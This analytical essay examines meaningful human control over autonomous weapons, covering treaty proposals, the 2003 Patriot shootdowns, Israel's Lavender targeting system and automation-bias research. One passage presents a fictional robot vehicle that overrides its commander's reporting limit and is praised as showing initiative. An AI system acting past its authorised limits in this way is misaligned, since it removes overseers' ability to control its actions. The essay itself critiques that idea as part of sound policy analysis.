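Amoroso and Tamburrini, in *Filling the Empty Box* (2019), tried to write rules that a treaty could contain. They want human control to keep malfunctions from harming civilians, to keep someone answerable, and to leave decisions about people's lives to a moral agent. Since they doubt that one arrangement can do this for every weapon, they use a scale of five levels, adapted from the roboticist Noel Sharkey:

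1. A person selects the target and starts the attack.
2. Software suggests targets and a person chooses among them.
3. Software selects a target and a person must approve it before the attack.
4. Software selects and attacks targets while a supervisor watches and can abort.
5. Software selects and attacks targets within a mission that someone defined at activation, and no person takes any further part.

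Level one or two is the default, but states could agree on exceptions through if-then rules that set the level of control according to the mission, the surroundings and the weapon's abilities. Level four might be enough for Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets. A sentry robot on the edge of the Korean demilitarised zone would need at least level three because, although there are no civilians there, someone has to check whether a targeted soldier is wounded or surrendering. Loitering, learning and operating in a swarm always count in favour of more human control.

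This scheme gives clearer answers than the others, mainly because its default is close to per-action approval. But the person at the fire button also approves each attack, so her role could be mistaken for level three control. Amoroso and Tamburrini try to rule this out through training and design requirements. Operators would have to learn to resist automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without checking it enough, and the weapon would have to explain its proposals in terms they can understand. Amoroso and Tamburrini conceded in 2019 that systems built on deep neural networks had difficulty providing such explanations.

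### Control by many people, by software or by command

Most of these proposals place control with one person at or near the moment of attack. Merel Ekelhof objects, in *Moving Beyond Semantics on Autonomous Weapons* (2019), that military targeting already spreads control over many people and stages. In a planned air strike, analysts study the target, specialists choose the bomb and estimate the damage, a lawyer advises, and a commander approves. The pilot, who may then release the bomb through cloud at a set of coordinates, knows less about the target than almost anyone else involved, yet few people would say the strike lacked human control. If that is right, diplomats should examine the whole process, not just the last person in it.

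In 2016, Article 36 granted that a commander's information may come from a wide system of people and machines, but insisted that an understanding of the aim, the weapon and the context must come together somewhere in an informed judgment. Amoroso and Tamburrini criticise a Dutch proposal to locate control at the planning stage. Planning may be enough for targets known in advance, but a loitering weapon looks for targets of opportunity, and conditions may change after the planners have finished. Ekelhof's account works well for the planned air strike because people selected and studied the target. When the weapon selects the target, it may strike something that no one has examined.

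*Autonomous control is human control*, a post on the ICRC's law blog that does not state the organisation's own position, questions whether using an autonomous weapon means giving up control. It argues that an autonomous weapon is a computer running software that people wrote, so barring malfunctions, everything it does follows from a process that people defined. The commander therefore chooses between a human decision made live and one made earlier and encoded. On this view, meaningful human control means whatever measures, human or technical, ensure that an operation follows the commander's intent and the law, whether or not they involve a person in the loop.

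Readers of the post doubted that programmers could anticipate what a learning machine would learn. The author answered that developers would have to constrain the learning in advance, but left open whether they must foresee every change or only keep behaviour within acceptable limits. Another reader asked whether a programmer's decision to write the software corresponds to an assessment that a particular object is a military objective. Article 36 also treats autonomous weapons as tools, not agents, but draws the opposite conclusion. It argues that if only people can apply the law, nobody can program the judgment into a machine without abandoning the case-by-case assessment that the law requires. The author acknowledges in the post that users may be making only "broader, more policy-like decisions" and relying on software to apply them to individual targets. Both sides can therefore describe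 the same launch in the same way but disagree about whether a policy can replace a judgment on the particular attack.

The Australian article also argues that there is little need for a new legal principle, because commanders who follow existing law will naturally exercise human control and no definition could cover every battlefield. It still recommends that Australia adopt the phrase in policy to help ensure that commanders comply with the law.

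Hepworth, Assaad and colleagues (2026) propose replacing the word "control" with "command". In *Meaningful Human Command*, they argue that control suits closely managed machines and relies on links that an enemy can jam. They prefer mission command, in which a commander states the purpose and limits of a task and lets subordinates decide how to carry it out. The philosopher Kate Devitt had used the term "meaningful human command" differently in 2023, for instructions modelled on the advance directives that patients write about their medical care.

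Hepworth and colleagues illustrate their proposal with a fictional robot vehicle that carries a wounded soldier to hospital. The commander orders it to notify him, with a recommendation, if a change of route would add more than 5 per cent to the journey time. A fallen tree forces a detour that adds 7 per cent. The vehicle tries to report this, but the message does not get through, and it takes the detour without his approval. The commander approves when the news reaches him partway through. Hepworth and colleagues present this as disciplined initiative, a quality that armies want in subordinates.

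A weapon that behaved this way would break the Pentagon's rule on time and area by continuing without further input. There was good reason for the vehicle to continue, because the soldier might have died if it had stopped. When a munition stops, its user usually loses only a chance to hit a target, while one that goes beyond its limits may kill people whom nobody considered, and approval afterwards does not help them. Mission command also relies on subordinates who understand what their commander wants. The authors accept that a machine cannot share in mutual trust and describe shared understanding between people and machines as an open research problem.

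### One munition under different limits

Suppose at 06:00 a commander authorizes a loitering munition to attack air-defence radars in a 10-by-10-kilometre area for four hours. The munition has one warhead and homes in on the signal of a single type of military radar. Drones have watched the area overnight and found three such radars in farmland and no civilian source of a similar signal. An operator can see what is near the radars and call the munition off until it dives.

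The weapon is autonomous because the commander has described the target but not selected it. Under the US standard it needs both senior reviews, since it is not one of the exempt defensive weapons. After that, she may launch it if the attack is lawful, and nobody has to approve the particular radar. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions also allow the launch, provided that she understands the weapon. Article 36's elements are probably met too, because her information is fresh and the operator can intervene, although four hours is long compared with the flight of a sensor-fused shell. The tracking and tracing conditions are met as long as the operator keeps looking for reasons to stop, such as an ambulance parked beside a radar. The "command" model also allows a bounded task like this one. Amoroso and Tamburrini would object because the munition is at level four, which they might accept only for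 purely defensive weapons. They would require an operator to choose the radar unless states had agreed on an exception.

In *Taming Killer Robots*, Cook proposes judging autonomous weapons by time, geography and discernment. The example can be made harder in each respect.

If the area grows to 200 by 200 kilometres, it is 400 times as large and probably includes towns, an airport and several enemy formations. The directive sets no maximum area, so the US standard still permits the launch if the reviewers approved missions of this kind and the attack is lawful. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions might also permit it if the commander has good evidence that these radars are always far from civilians. Article 36 would very likely object because "any radar of this type in the region" is hardly a specific objective and she cannot know the surroundings of each radar. Roff and Moyes would also ask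 whether she was still making a tactical decision or was now running a campaign. To satisfy them, she could divide the region into smaller areas and have someone who knows each area judge the attack there. The large area would be much easier to justify over open sea, where only enemy warships carried the radar.

If the area is small again but the authorization lasts three days, the enemy may have moved a radar next to a clinic by the second night, or the two governments may have agreed on a ceasefire. The US standard can accept three days because the commander intended that period, although the law still requires her side to cancel the attack if it learns about the clinic. Horowitz and Scharre's conditions do not settle whether information that was sufficient at launch must remain sufficient. Article 36 holds that it must, so someone would have to judge the attack again as the facts changed.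 UNIDIR wondered whether forces would simply reactivate a weapon at the end of each permitted period. The person renewing the authorization would then have little more control than the person at the fire button.

If jamming then cuts the link, the munition cannot respond to the ceasefire, so tracking fails. But tracing may still hold, because the commander understood this risk when she launched and accepted responsibility for it. Under the "command" model, a machine that has lost contact keeps carrying out its commander's original intent, even though she may now want the opposite.

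In the final case, the area and the four hours are unchanged, but the munition targets vehicles instead of radars and recognises them by engine heat. The area is farmland, so the munition could hit a tractor or a passing school bus. The attack fails both Horowitz and Scharre's second condition and Article 36's elements, because the commander cannot know that whatever the munition hits will be a lawful target. It also fails the tracking condition, because the weapon responds to heat, while the commander cares about whose vehicle it is. The directive would require new reviews for such a different kind of target, but it does not prohibit targeting vehicles as a class. A refusal would have to come from the reviewers or the law on distinction.

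If the area is instead desert, empty except for a moving enemy tank battalion, the US standard and Horowitz and Scharre's conditions would permit the launch. Article 36 might accept it as an attack on a bounded group of vehicles. Amoroso and Tamburrini would still want a person to approve the attack on each tank, because its crew may be trying to surrender.

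## Patriot missiles in 2003 and permission given before the target appears

For decades, air defence crews have given weapons advance permission to fire because incoming missiles leave little time for discussion. During the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the US Army's Patriot batteries, surface-to-air systems used against aircraft and missiles, shot down two allied aircraft and killed three airmen. The inquiries that followed describe in unusual detail what the crews had authorized, what they knew, and how much the software decided for them.

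### How a crew authorizes in advance

Much of the decision is made before any target appears. Bode and Watts (2021) describe the usual sequence in *Meaning-less Human Control*. The radar detects an object, and the system works out its path and speed, then checks it against approved engagement zones, which reflect the flight paths of civilian and friendly aircraft. Some systems also send a radio query, called identification friend or foe (IFF), that a friendly aircraft's transponder should answer. If several threats appear at once, the software ranks them by preset rules. The Patriot's software also classifies each object, for example as an aircraft, a ballistic missile or an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. Rules of engagement then determine which classes the crew may fire at.

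The crew also chooses a firing mode. According to Hawley's *Patriot Wars* (2017), a Patriot in semi-automatic mode fires only if an operator authorizes the engagement, while in automatic mode it fires unless an operator stops it. Semi-automatic mode is therefore per-action approval, and automatic mode is prior authorization with a veto. Several short-range systems in Bode and Watts's survey reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it. An operator can't learn much in six seconds that isn't already on the screen, so operators have to exercise most of their judgment when they choose the settings.

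Hawley, an Army engineering psychologist who began working on Patriot in the late 1970s, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, a 1970s American system for stopping nuclear missiles at the edge of space. Patriot works lower, in airspace full of friendly aircraft, where mistakes are more likely, so the Army's first guidance told crews not to use automatic mode. That changed in the 1991 Gulf War, when crews needed it to engage Iraqi Scud missiles, and the Army came out of the war confident in it. In an unpublished 1992 paper, Hawley warned against relying on the automatic mode.

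### The Tornado

Early on 23 March 2003, local time, a Patriot missile hit a Royal Air Force Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait, killing the pilot and navigator. The aircraft had just begun its descent and was at about 18,000 feet. The British Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the inquiry.

The Patriot crew were watching for Iraqi ballistic missiles when their display showed a Tornado as an anti-radiation missile coming straight at them. They had about a minute to decide whether to fire. They sent an IFF query and got no answer. The track met all the criteria for an anti-radiation missile, and the rules of engagement let the crew fire at one in self-defence, so they launched. The inquiry found that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its flight path changed.

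The inquiry listed eight contributory factors. The criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles covered missiles from all over the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and were so broad that a descending Tornado met them. The aircraft's transponder had a fault, most likely a power failure that the cockpit did not display. The battery could send encrypted queries, but the codes for a simpler, unencrypted mode that all coalition aircraft used had not been loaded. Its communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the crew could reach battalion headquarters only through a neighbouring battery's radio and had no wider picture of the airspace. The inquiry calls this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was working on its own, not that software fired the missile.

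The British summary doesn't name the firing mode, but it describes a crew who considered this track and launched at it. DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports that US Central Command concluded the crew fired in "perceived self-defense" and followed existing procedures. Bode and Watts, citing a book by Scharre, write that a 22-year-old second lieutenant just out of training made the decision. That decision, made just before the shot, did not save the Tornado because the lieutenant relied on the system's wrong classification.

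### The F/A-18

After the loss of the Tornado, commanders added a safeguard meant to give people a second look at each target. Hawley writes that batteries stayed in automatic mode but kept their launchers on standby, so nothing could fire until someone brought a launcher to ready.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track of a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion level ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." According to Hawley, the director only wanted to prepare to fire, and either did not know or did not remember that the batteries were in automatic mode. The first available launcher fired as soon as it was ready. It fired a PAC-3, an interceptor that switches on its own seeker as it nears the target. There was no ballistic missile, and the interceptor hit a US Navy F/A-18 returning to the carrier Kitty Hawk, killing the pilot, 30-year-old Lieutenant Nathan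 White.

Central Command published a different version in December 2004. According to NBC News' *Navy jet misidentified before shootdown*, two batteries told a command centre that they had detected an incoming Iraqi missile, and soldiers then violated standard launch procedures. The summary did not identify the procedures. *Investigation Finds U.S. Missiles Downed Navy Jet* (Ricks, 2004), a newspaper report archived in the AI Incident Database, adds that the command centre ordered the launch of two missiles.

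Central Command describes an order to fire, while Hawley describes an order to get ready that led the software to fire. The summary may have described the order by its effect, since Hawley considers it tantamount to an order to engage. His account is more specific and explains how the shot could have happened without anyone intending it. But he published it almost 14 years later, and it depends on what the director had in mind. The accounts also differ on blame. Hawley reports that an Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he had not aborted the missile in flight, while a Central Command spokeswoman told Ricks that no disciplinary action was warranted.

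Neither version has anyone approving an attack on the F/A-18. At most, a person approved an attack on a missile that did not exist.

### Training, trust and the number of friendly aircraft

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the Secretary of Defense, judged Patriot's missile defence in the war a substantial success. Crews engaged all nine ballistic missiles that threatened the areas they were defending, and none did any damage. But coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties in the same 30 days, more than 4,000 for every enemy missile. With about 60 Patriot units deployed, the board estimated that units could have had millions of opportunities to observe a friendly aircraft, so even a very rare error could kill someone.

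If the software mistakes a friendly aircraft for a missile once in a million observations, three million observations will produce three false alarms. Alongside the nine real ones, that makes a quarter of all alarms false. Under a heavy attack, with hundreds of real missiles and few aircraft, nearly all of the same software's alarms would be correct. In the actual war, two of Patriot's 11 engagements hit friendly aircraft.

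The board found that Patriot's operating protocol was "largely automatic" and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. This design suits heavy missile attacks but was poorly suited to the war in Iraq. The encrypted IFF system performed very badly, as it had in many exercises, and the board was puzzled that nobody had fixed it. The board recommended giving operators more oversight and control.

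Hawley would agree about the trust, but he doubts that people can provide reliable oversight. In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, then head of the Army's air defence branch, asked the Army Research Laboratory to study the crews' performance. He was worried about a "lack of vigilance" and "unwarranted trust in automation", according to Armed Forces Journal's *Not by widgets alone*. Vane described the crews' job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley argues that people are bad at watching a machine that almost always works. Their attention drifts, their skills decay, and when something unusual happens they need time to work out what is going on.

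The Army had made this worse after 1991 by cutting its crews' training and experience. Training consisted largely of rote drills, so operators were no better than the software at handling unforeseen situations. In Hawley's view, a badly trained crew turns an automated weapon into a "de facto fully automated system". The Pentagon required "positive human control" of such weapons but never clearly defined it. He found that officials considered the requirement met if a "warm body" was at the console.

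Crews have since learned to question the system's classifications, and their training includes incidents like those of 2003. But as of 2017 the training was not much longer, and soldiers still moved on to other jobs before they became experts. Similar mistakes kept occurring in tests of new software when events did not go as scripted.

*Machine Failing* (2024) uses the Patriot incidents to support a theory that flaws in how the military buys systems and develops software contribute to accidents. Hawley similarly complains that the Pentagon usually leaves serious testing until a design is almost finished, when it is too late to change much about how people and software work together.

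### Whether practice has lowered the standard

Bode and Watts argue that air defence has changed what governments accept as human control. They catalogued 28 systems used by at least 60 states: 11 short-range systems, 11 that defend wider areas, and six built against ballistic missiles. They also studied four systems that had shot down civilian or friendly aircraft. They conclude that successive upgrades have moved operators from controlling these weapons to supervising them. Operators now have a small but "impossibly complex" job, because they must catch the machine's rare errors in seconds without fully understanding how it makes decisions. Because states have kept using these systems anyway, Bode and Watts see an unspoken norm that this much human control is enough. They fear that this norm will undercut any treaty standard of meaningful human control.

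They want a treaty to require that operators understand how the weapon selects targets and where it tends to fail, know enough about the situation, and be able to question what the machine proposes. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado did not fully meet any of these conditions.

The evidence that operators struggle is stronger than the evidence for a norm. The catalogue relies on public sources, including manufacturers' marketing, and Bode and Watts acknowledge that a weapon with an automatic mode may not be used in that mode. They picked their four case studies because something had gone wrong, so the cases show how control fails but not how often. Too much trust in automation doesn't explain all four. When the cruiser USS Vincennes shot down an Iranian airliner in 1988, its instruments correctly showed the airliner's movement, but the crew disregarded them. The Iranian operator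 who shot down a Ukrainian airliner in 2020, killing 176 people, had tried to reach his superiors for authorization but couldn't. Bode and Watts think his system was probably in manual mode.

The American response to the 2003 incidents also does not fully fit the idea that the standard has fallen. After the F/A-18 was lost, the Air Force took away the Patriot units' authority to fire, even in self-defence, and required its own specific authorization for every shot. Hawley wrote in 2017 that a similar restriction was still in force. That rule is stricter than the pre-war one, although the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons is more lenient in exempting many supervised defensive systems from senior review.

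### The case for permission in advance

The Air Force's rule also shows how requiring approval for each action can weaken a defense. Hawley writes that there is often too little time to obtain authorization against a ballistic missile, so the rule effectively removed Patriot from combat. Fortunately, Iraq fired no more ballistic missiles that Patriot had to stop. Hawley also accepts that a crew facing many missiles at once needs a high degree of automation, because operators could be overwhelmed if they insisted on handling each one. War on the Rocks' *When the world's at stake* makes the same point about ships defending themselves at superhuman speed, where having a human in the loop can be worse than having none.

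Some campaigners for a treaty accept such systems too. Bode and Watts quote a 2020 paper in which the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots judged that Israel's Iron Dome and the Phalanx gun on warships seem to be under meaningful human control. Both systems work within tight limits in fairly controlled surroundings, attack munitions rather than people, and let a person override them.

This is persuasive for a gun that protects one ship on open water from whatever is about to hit it, but less so for Patriot, which reaches much farther and shares its airspace with friendly pilots. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado were also following a rule about munitions, which let them fire at anti-radiation missiles, but the software's description of such a missile was broad enough to include a Tornado. The crew also had a minute rather than six seconds. That was still short, but the inquiry thought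 that a better view of the airspace would have made them more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft.

### Drones that attack without a radio link

A drone operator may lose even the veto that a Patriot crew has. If jamming cuts the link after she has locked the drone on to a particular truck, the drone can finish the attack she chose, but she can no longer call it off. If the drone searches for another vehicle that fits a profile, it is acting on prior authorization, and she may never learn what it hit. A manufacturer could truthfully describe either drone as able to complete its mission without a link.

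A drone's capabilities do not show how soldiers used it. *Human-Machine Interaction and Human Agency in the Military Domain* says that people usually approve loitering munitions' strikes, but that the munitions appear to have the potential to apply force without human intervention. To establish that one did so, investigators need evidence from the particular attack. The New York Times investigation of the July 2026 strike in Zaporizhzhia offers such evidence, but that Russian drone had no radio link, so the case does not show what a drone does when it loses one.

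As with the Patriots of 2003, people had described the Zaporizhzhia drone's targets before it encountered them. But a Patriot crew could send an IFF query and abort a missile in flight, whereas nobody could intervene once the drone was on its way.

### The limits that mattered in 2003

The limit on the kind of target mattered most for the Tornado, and it was too loose. The British inquiry wanted "much tauter" criteria, based on the missiles Iraq was known to have. With tighter criteria, the software may fail to recognise a real missile that flies a little differently from its profile, and somebody has to weigh that risk against the danger to friendly aircraft. Since there were thousands of friendly sorties for every enemy missile, there was a good case for accepting a higher risk of missing a missile.

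Geographic limits could also have helped. The Tornado followed the published procedure for returning to base, but whoever wrote it had not considered where the Patriot batteries were or how far their missiles could reach. The Defense Science Board recommended safe return corridors for aircraft.

The permission also did not depend on the crew having the information they needed. The battery kept its authority to fire in self-defence although it lacked a set of IFF codes and a direct link to headquarters. Commanders could have made that authority conditional on having both, or required extra checks until the missing equipment arrived. Either measure would have left the battery more exposed to a real anti-radiation missile.

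The standby order worked as a limit until the director lifted it. By then, at least in Hawley's account, "ready" also meant "fire". A separate order to fire would have given the director another chance to look at the track. He might still have given the order, because Central Command's summary indicates that the people in the command centre believed the missile was real. Even then, White would have been safe if the interceptor had been able to tell a fighter from a ballistic missile and had homed in only on ballistic missiles.

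## The Lavender system in Gaza and human approval of machine-proposed targets

A Patriot crew has to act before a missile arrives, but the Israeli intelligence officers who chose whom to bomb in Gaza in late 2023 had no such deadline. The Israeli military and its critics both say a person checked each target, but they disagree about how much that person decided.

The dispute centres on Lavender, a military computer system that combines intelligence on people in Gaza. Yuval Abraham revealed it in *Lavender* (2024), an investigation for the Israeli sister publications +972 Magazine and Local Call. He relied on six unnamed intelligence officers who had served in the war and had used AI to generate targets.

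According to them, developers trained Lavender on data about known members of the armed wings of Hamas and Palestinian Islamic Jihad. The software then searched for the same characteristics in surveillance data on most of Gaza's 2.3 million residents. It scored almost everyone from 1 to 100 on how likely they were to be a militant. A book by the commander of Unit 8200, an Israeli intelligence unit, gives examples of what could raise a score in such a system: sharing a WhatsApp group with a known militant, changing phones every few months or moving house often. GreatReporter's *From 50 Targets a Year to 100 a Day* (2026) points out that people fleeing a war also change phones and addresses.

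Anyone who scored above a threshold became a potential target. At its peak the list held about 37,000 people, but B., a senior officer, told Abraham that the total depended on where the army set the threshold. On days when officers ran out of targets, they lowered it. When the army used a broader definition of a Hamas operative, the list began to fill with police officers and civil defence workers.

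The computer scientist Rainer Rehak calls the method positive-unlabeled learning in *Civilian harm is pre-programmed into the system* (2026), an interview with him and the lawyer Taylor Kate Woodcock. Such software learns from data on a few confirmed militants and a very large number of people whose status is unknown. It has no confirmed civilians to learn from, so its developers can't measure how often it wrongly marks civilians unless someone investigates a sample of the people it marks.

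### What the officers checked

Abraham's sources said that about two weeks into the war, intelligence staff checked several hundred of Lavender's names, chosen at random, and judged 90 per cent of them to be affiliated with Hamas. The army then approved the use of Lavender's lists without a fresh investigation of each person. From then on, the sources said, officers had to treat a marked name almost as an order and did not have to look at the intelligence behind it.

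For suspected junior militants, the only remaining check was for an officer to confirm that the target was a man, usually by listening to his voice, because the armed groups have no women in their ranks. B. said he spent about 20 seconds on each target and reviewed dozens a day. He felt he had "zero added value as a human, apart from being a stamp of approval". He knew little more about each target than the operator in Article 36's example, who presses a fire button whenever a light comes on.

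The figure of 20 seconds is one officer's estimate of the time he spent on one step. The officer, B., added that a strike still depended on an examination of the expected harm to civilians. Rehak later turns the figure into a maximum for every target, which the testimony doesn't support.

The check could catch a mistake only if the person the software had marked was a woman. B. said that most of Lavender's errors arose when a Hamas member had given his phone to a son, a brother or a stranger. A son or brother would pass the check. Other sources mentioned errors involving relatives of militants and people who shared an operative's name and nickname.

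If the error rate in the sample held for the whole list, about 3,700 of the 37,000 people were wrongly listed. If the staff had checked 300 names, for example, the list's true accuracy would probably lie between 87 and 93 per cent, so sampling error matters little. But they tested only the list as it stood that week. Lowering the threshold adds people who resemble known militants less, so the share of errors probably rose whenever officers lowered it, and the sample could not show by how much.

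On this account, the army made its main decision when it accepted the sample results and authorized treating people with high scores as militants. The later checks looked like approval of each action but added almost nothing to that earlier authorization.

Two sources described a similar shortcut for civilian deaths. They said that during the first weeks of the war, officers were allowed to kill up to 15 or 20 civilians along with each junior operative. A fixed allowance settles proportionality in advance, without the officer considering the particular family at risk.

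Some officers defended the system. One thought it wasteful to spend an analyst's time on a junior militant and accepted that mistakes would kill people. B. trusted a statistical method more than a soldier who had lost a friend two days earlier. Grief and anger may distort human judgment, but the sources gave no error rate for analysts working without Lavender, so it is hard to tell whether the software made more mistakes than they would have. Even a more accurate list would contain errors that a real check could find.

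### The Israeli reply and the state of the evidence

The Israel Defense Forces (IDF) rejects this account. In a reply to the Guardian, which had also received Abraham's material, it called Lavender a database for cross-referencing intelligence sources, not a list of confirmed operatives whom forces may attack. It denied using any AI system that identifies militants or tries to predict whether someone is one.

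A longer IDF (2024) statement, last updated in October 2026, sets out three human decisions. An analyst independently investigates a person and identifies him as a target. An authorised intelligence officer approves the identification. An operational commander then decides whether to strike, after an individual assessment of the military advantage and the likely harm to civilians. Nobody may rely solely on a person's presence in the database.

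The military also argues that Abraham's sources saw too little of the process. In October 2026, responding to *NAZA*, a documentary Abraham directed with Rachel Szor, it said that intelligence staff usually know only the first stages of planning (Ben Kimon, *Nearly month after controversy, IDF hits back at 'NAZA' film*, 2026). In *Expedient or Reckless?* (Opinio Juris, 2024), the Israeli academics Tal Mimran and Gal Dahan similarly describe the software's output as very preliminary and say that legal advisers and more senior officers examine it later in a "target room".

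Much of both accounts could be true. The IDF mostly describes what its rules require, while the sources describe what they did in the first weeks of the war. An officer can break a rule, or a superior can tell him to ignore it. Later stages would have corrected Lavender's errors only if someone there checked the target's identity again. A commander may assume that the analyst has already confirmed it, while the analyst assumes that the commander will check.

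There is evidence against the IDF's initial denial that Lavender predicts who is a militant. In a 2023 lecture at Tel Aviv University, the head of Unit 8200's data science and AI centre described a system that finds "dangerous people" by their similarity to known militants. His slides, which Abraham obtained, show the system rating Palestinians, and he said that his unit ranked the results and set a threshold. He also stressed that people make the decisions. The IDF's current statement denies that its tools select targets autonomously, which is narrower than its first denial.

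A separate investigation also gives some support to the claim that the army loosened its limits on civilian deaths. The investigation, described in GreatReporter's *Israeli Soldiers Describe How Palestinian Families Came to Be Counted* (2026), used dozens of military records and more than 100 interviews. It found that an order issued at 1 p.m. on 7 October 2023 let mid-ranking officers approve strikes on low-ranking fighters that risked up to 20 civilian lives. The military acknowledges numerical thresholds but says they determined how senior the approving officer had to be, and that the officer still had to judge whether the harm was excessive.

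The figures specific to Lavender are much less well supported, because they come only from unnamed people. One person in *NAZA* gives an error rate of 15 per cent and says the system linked 60,000 to 70,000 phone numbers to Hamas members. The Times of Israel's *NAZA’s claims about IDF conduct in Gaza are grave* objects that the film offers no independent verification. According to The Times of Israel's *‘NAZA’ director accuses Israeli media of ignoring Gaza civilian deaths* (2026), Abraham replied on Israeli television that the film-makers had verified the speakers' identities and the cases, and that Guardian editors had seen the raw material. Abraham reported both the article and the film, so neither can independently confirm the other.

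Human Rights Watch (2024) concluded from its own analysis that four digital tools the Israeli military uses in Gaza rely on faulty data and inexact approximations, but it could not fully see what data goes into Lavender. The 37,000 names, the 10 per cent error rate and the 20 seconds therefore still depend on Abraham's sources, even when other writers repeat them.

### Why a rule on autonomous weapons may miss it

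By most definitions Lavender is not an autonomous weapon, because it does not engage targets. It scores people, and an officer approves a name. Other software reports when that person seems to be at home, a commander orders a strike, and a pilot drops a bomb. Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns for a treaty on autonomous weapons, accepts that Lavender is a data processing system, not an autonomous weapon. RUSI's *The Israel Defense Forces' Use of AI in Gaza* adds that even software that creates targets would reasonably count as a decision-support system.

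A government could therefore obey a complete ban on autonomous weapons and still run the procedure that Abraham's sources described. The Pentagon's directive would not reach it either. Three of those sources said that the army used only unguided bombs against junior operatives marked by Lavender, and the directive leaves out unguided munitions as well as software that isn't part of a weapon. (The IDF says that the clear majority of the munitions it uses in strikes are precision-guided.)

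Lawyers could try to close the gap by reading "select" more strictly. If an officer approves every man on a list after hearing the man's voice, they could argue that the software selected the targets and the officer merely let the process continue. But a rule based on this reading would have to define how much checking counts as selection, which most definitions of an autonomous weapon don't attempt. It would also be an odd way to regulate an analyst's work, because it would change the definition of the weapon even though the bomb itself is ordinary.

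The law of armed conflict already applies to the use of targeting software such as Lavender. *Applying Precautions in Target Verification with AI Decision Support Systems* (Wolf, 2025) divides that use into legal qualification, classification, and identification and location, and considers what the duty to verify targets requires at each stage. The errors that Abraham's sources reported can be sorted by the same stages. One source said that developers had trained Lavender on employees of Hamas's Internal Security Ministry, whom he did not consider militants, so the category was too broad. The software could then give a militant's cousin a high score because he made similar calls. Even if it scored the right man, someone else might be carrying his phone. Checking the target's sex does little to catch any of these errors.

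States have begun to discuss military uses of AI beyond weapons. Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) covers Israel's digital tools as well as autonomous weapons. It is a briefing for informal exchanges in Geneva in June 2026, which the UN General Assembly had mandated.

### Experiments on automation bias

Officers may approve targets too readily even if nobody tells them to. RUSI suggests that automation bias, pressure to produce targets and fatigue together explain the hurried reviews in Gaza. In a 1999 laboratory study of automation bias, Linda Skitka and colleagues compared people who monitored instruments in a simulated flight task with and without a computer aid that was very reliable but not perfect. People with the aid missed events that it failed to flag. They also followed its wrong advice when valid instruments in front of them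 contradicted it.

Michael Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, and Lauren Kahn studied the question in a military setting in a 2024 experiment with about 9,000 adults in nine countries. Participants identified aircraft and could change their answers after advice from a human analyst or an AI. People with the least experience of AI were slightly inclined to distrust it. Those who knew a little tended to rely on it too much, and this over-reliance levelled off among those who knew most. A short course on AI might therefore make some officers trust it more without making them better at spotting its mistakes.

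None of this shows how often an intelligence officer would approve a wrong target in war. Horowitz and Kahn's participants were members of the public. No one died if they misidentified an aircraft, and they did not work night after night under a superior who wanted more names. Higher stakes might make an officer more careful, or he might become numb after approving many targets. The participants' task also had a clear right answer, because each aircraft was either friendly or hostile, whereas Abraham's sources could not agree on what made someone a Hamas operative.

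*Beyond Killer Robots* (Jungherr, Schlude and Rauchfleisch, 2026) surveyed another 9,000 people in nine countries, but about their attitudes rather than their performance. Respondents in every country supported fully autonomous lethal force least among six military uses of AI. Governments therefore have a political reason to keep a person in the procedure, whether or not that person catches errors.

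### The arithmetic of review

The number of reviewers an army needs depends on how many proposals it receives and how long each check takes. Aviv Kochavi, a former Israeli military chief, said that Habsora (the Gospel), a system that proposes buildings and other objects as targets, produced 100 targets in one day in May 2021. GreatReporter contrasts this with the earlier figure of 50 a year. Woodcock cites estimates of around 1,000 potential targets a day in Gaza and Lebanon over two years. Both daily figures are for proposals, not strikes, but they are useful for estimating how many reviewers would be needed.

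Spread over 24 hours, 100 proposals a day is about four an hour, and 1,000 is about 42. Suppose each reviewer can do six hours of careful checking a day. The army would then need this many reviewers:

| Time per check | 100 proposals a day | 1,000 proposals a day |
|---|---|---|
| 20 seconds | 1 | 1 |
| 10 minutes | 3 | 28 |
| 30 minutes | 9 | 84 |
| 2 hours | 34 | 334 |

One person can review 1,000 names in just over five and a half hours at 20 seconds each, or in 500 hours at half an hour each. If the army requires a second, independent reviewer who takes as long as the first, every figure in the table doubles.

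If the software proposes ten times as many people as targets and the number of reviewers stays the same, the reviewers have a tenth as much time for each person. Twenty reviewers who could spend 72 minutes on each of 100 proposals would have only about seven minutes for each of 1,000.

A large military could still review each name seriously. At half an hour per name, 100 reviewers would need about a month to work through a list of 37,000. This would slow the bombing and take analysts from other work. Lack of time also doesn't seem to fully explain the short checks, since by B.'s figures, 60 checks of 20 seconds each take only 20 minutes. He surely had other duties, but his superiors had also decided that a longer check wasn't worth making.

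### When an approval is a decision

A person approving a strike needs enough time to find a reason to reject it. A scenario on The Cove, an Australian Army website for professional development, gives a commander 90 seconds to authorise a strike that a partner's AI has recommended. His legal officer gets 30 of those seconds. That might be enough to confirm a fact already investigated, but it is hardly enough to discover that a phone has a new user. More time doesn't guarantee a better check. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had about a minute, but their screen mislabelled the aircraft throughout.

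The reviewer also needs information that could reveal the software's mistake. Suppose that 100 out of 1,000 proposals are wrong. If reviewers consult separate evidence and miss one error in five, 20 wrong targets get through. If they only recheck the phone records that caused the software's errors, nearly all 100 may get through, and a second reviewer with the same records won't help much. The first question The Cove proposes for legal officers is whether the target is lawful on evidence "independent of the AI". The IDF's rules also require an independent examination, but Abraham's sources say that in practice they didn't have to make one. Participants in Skitka's experiment had good evidence in front of them and still followed the machine, so an army may also have to make reviewers record their own view before they see the software's assessment.

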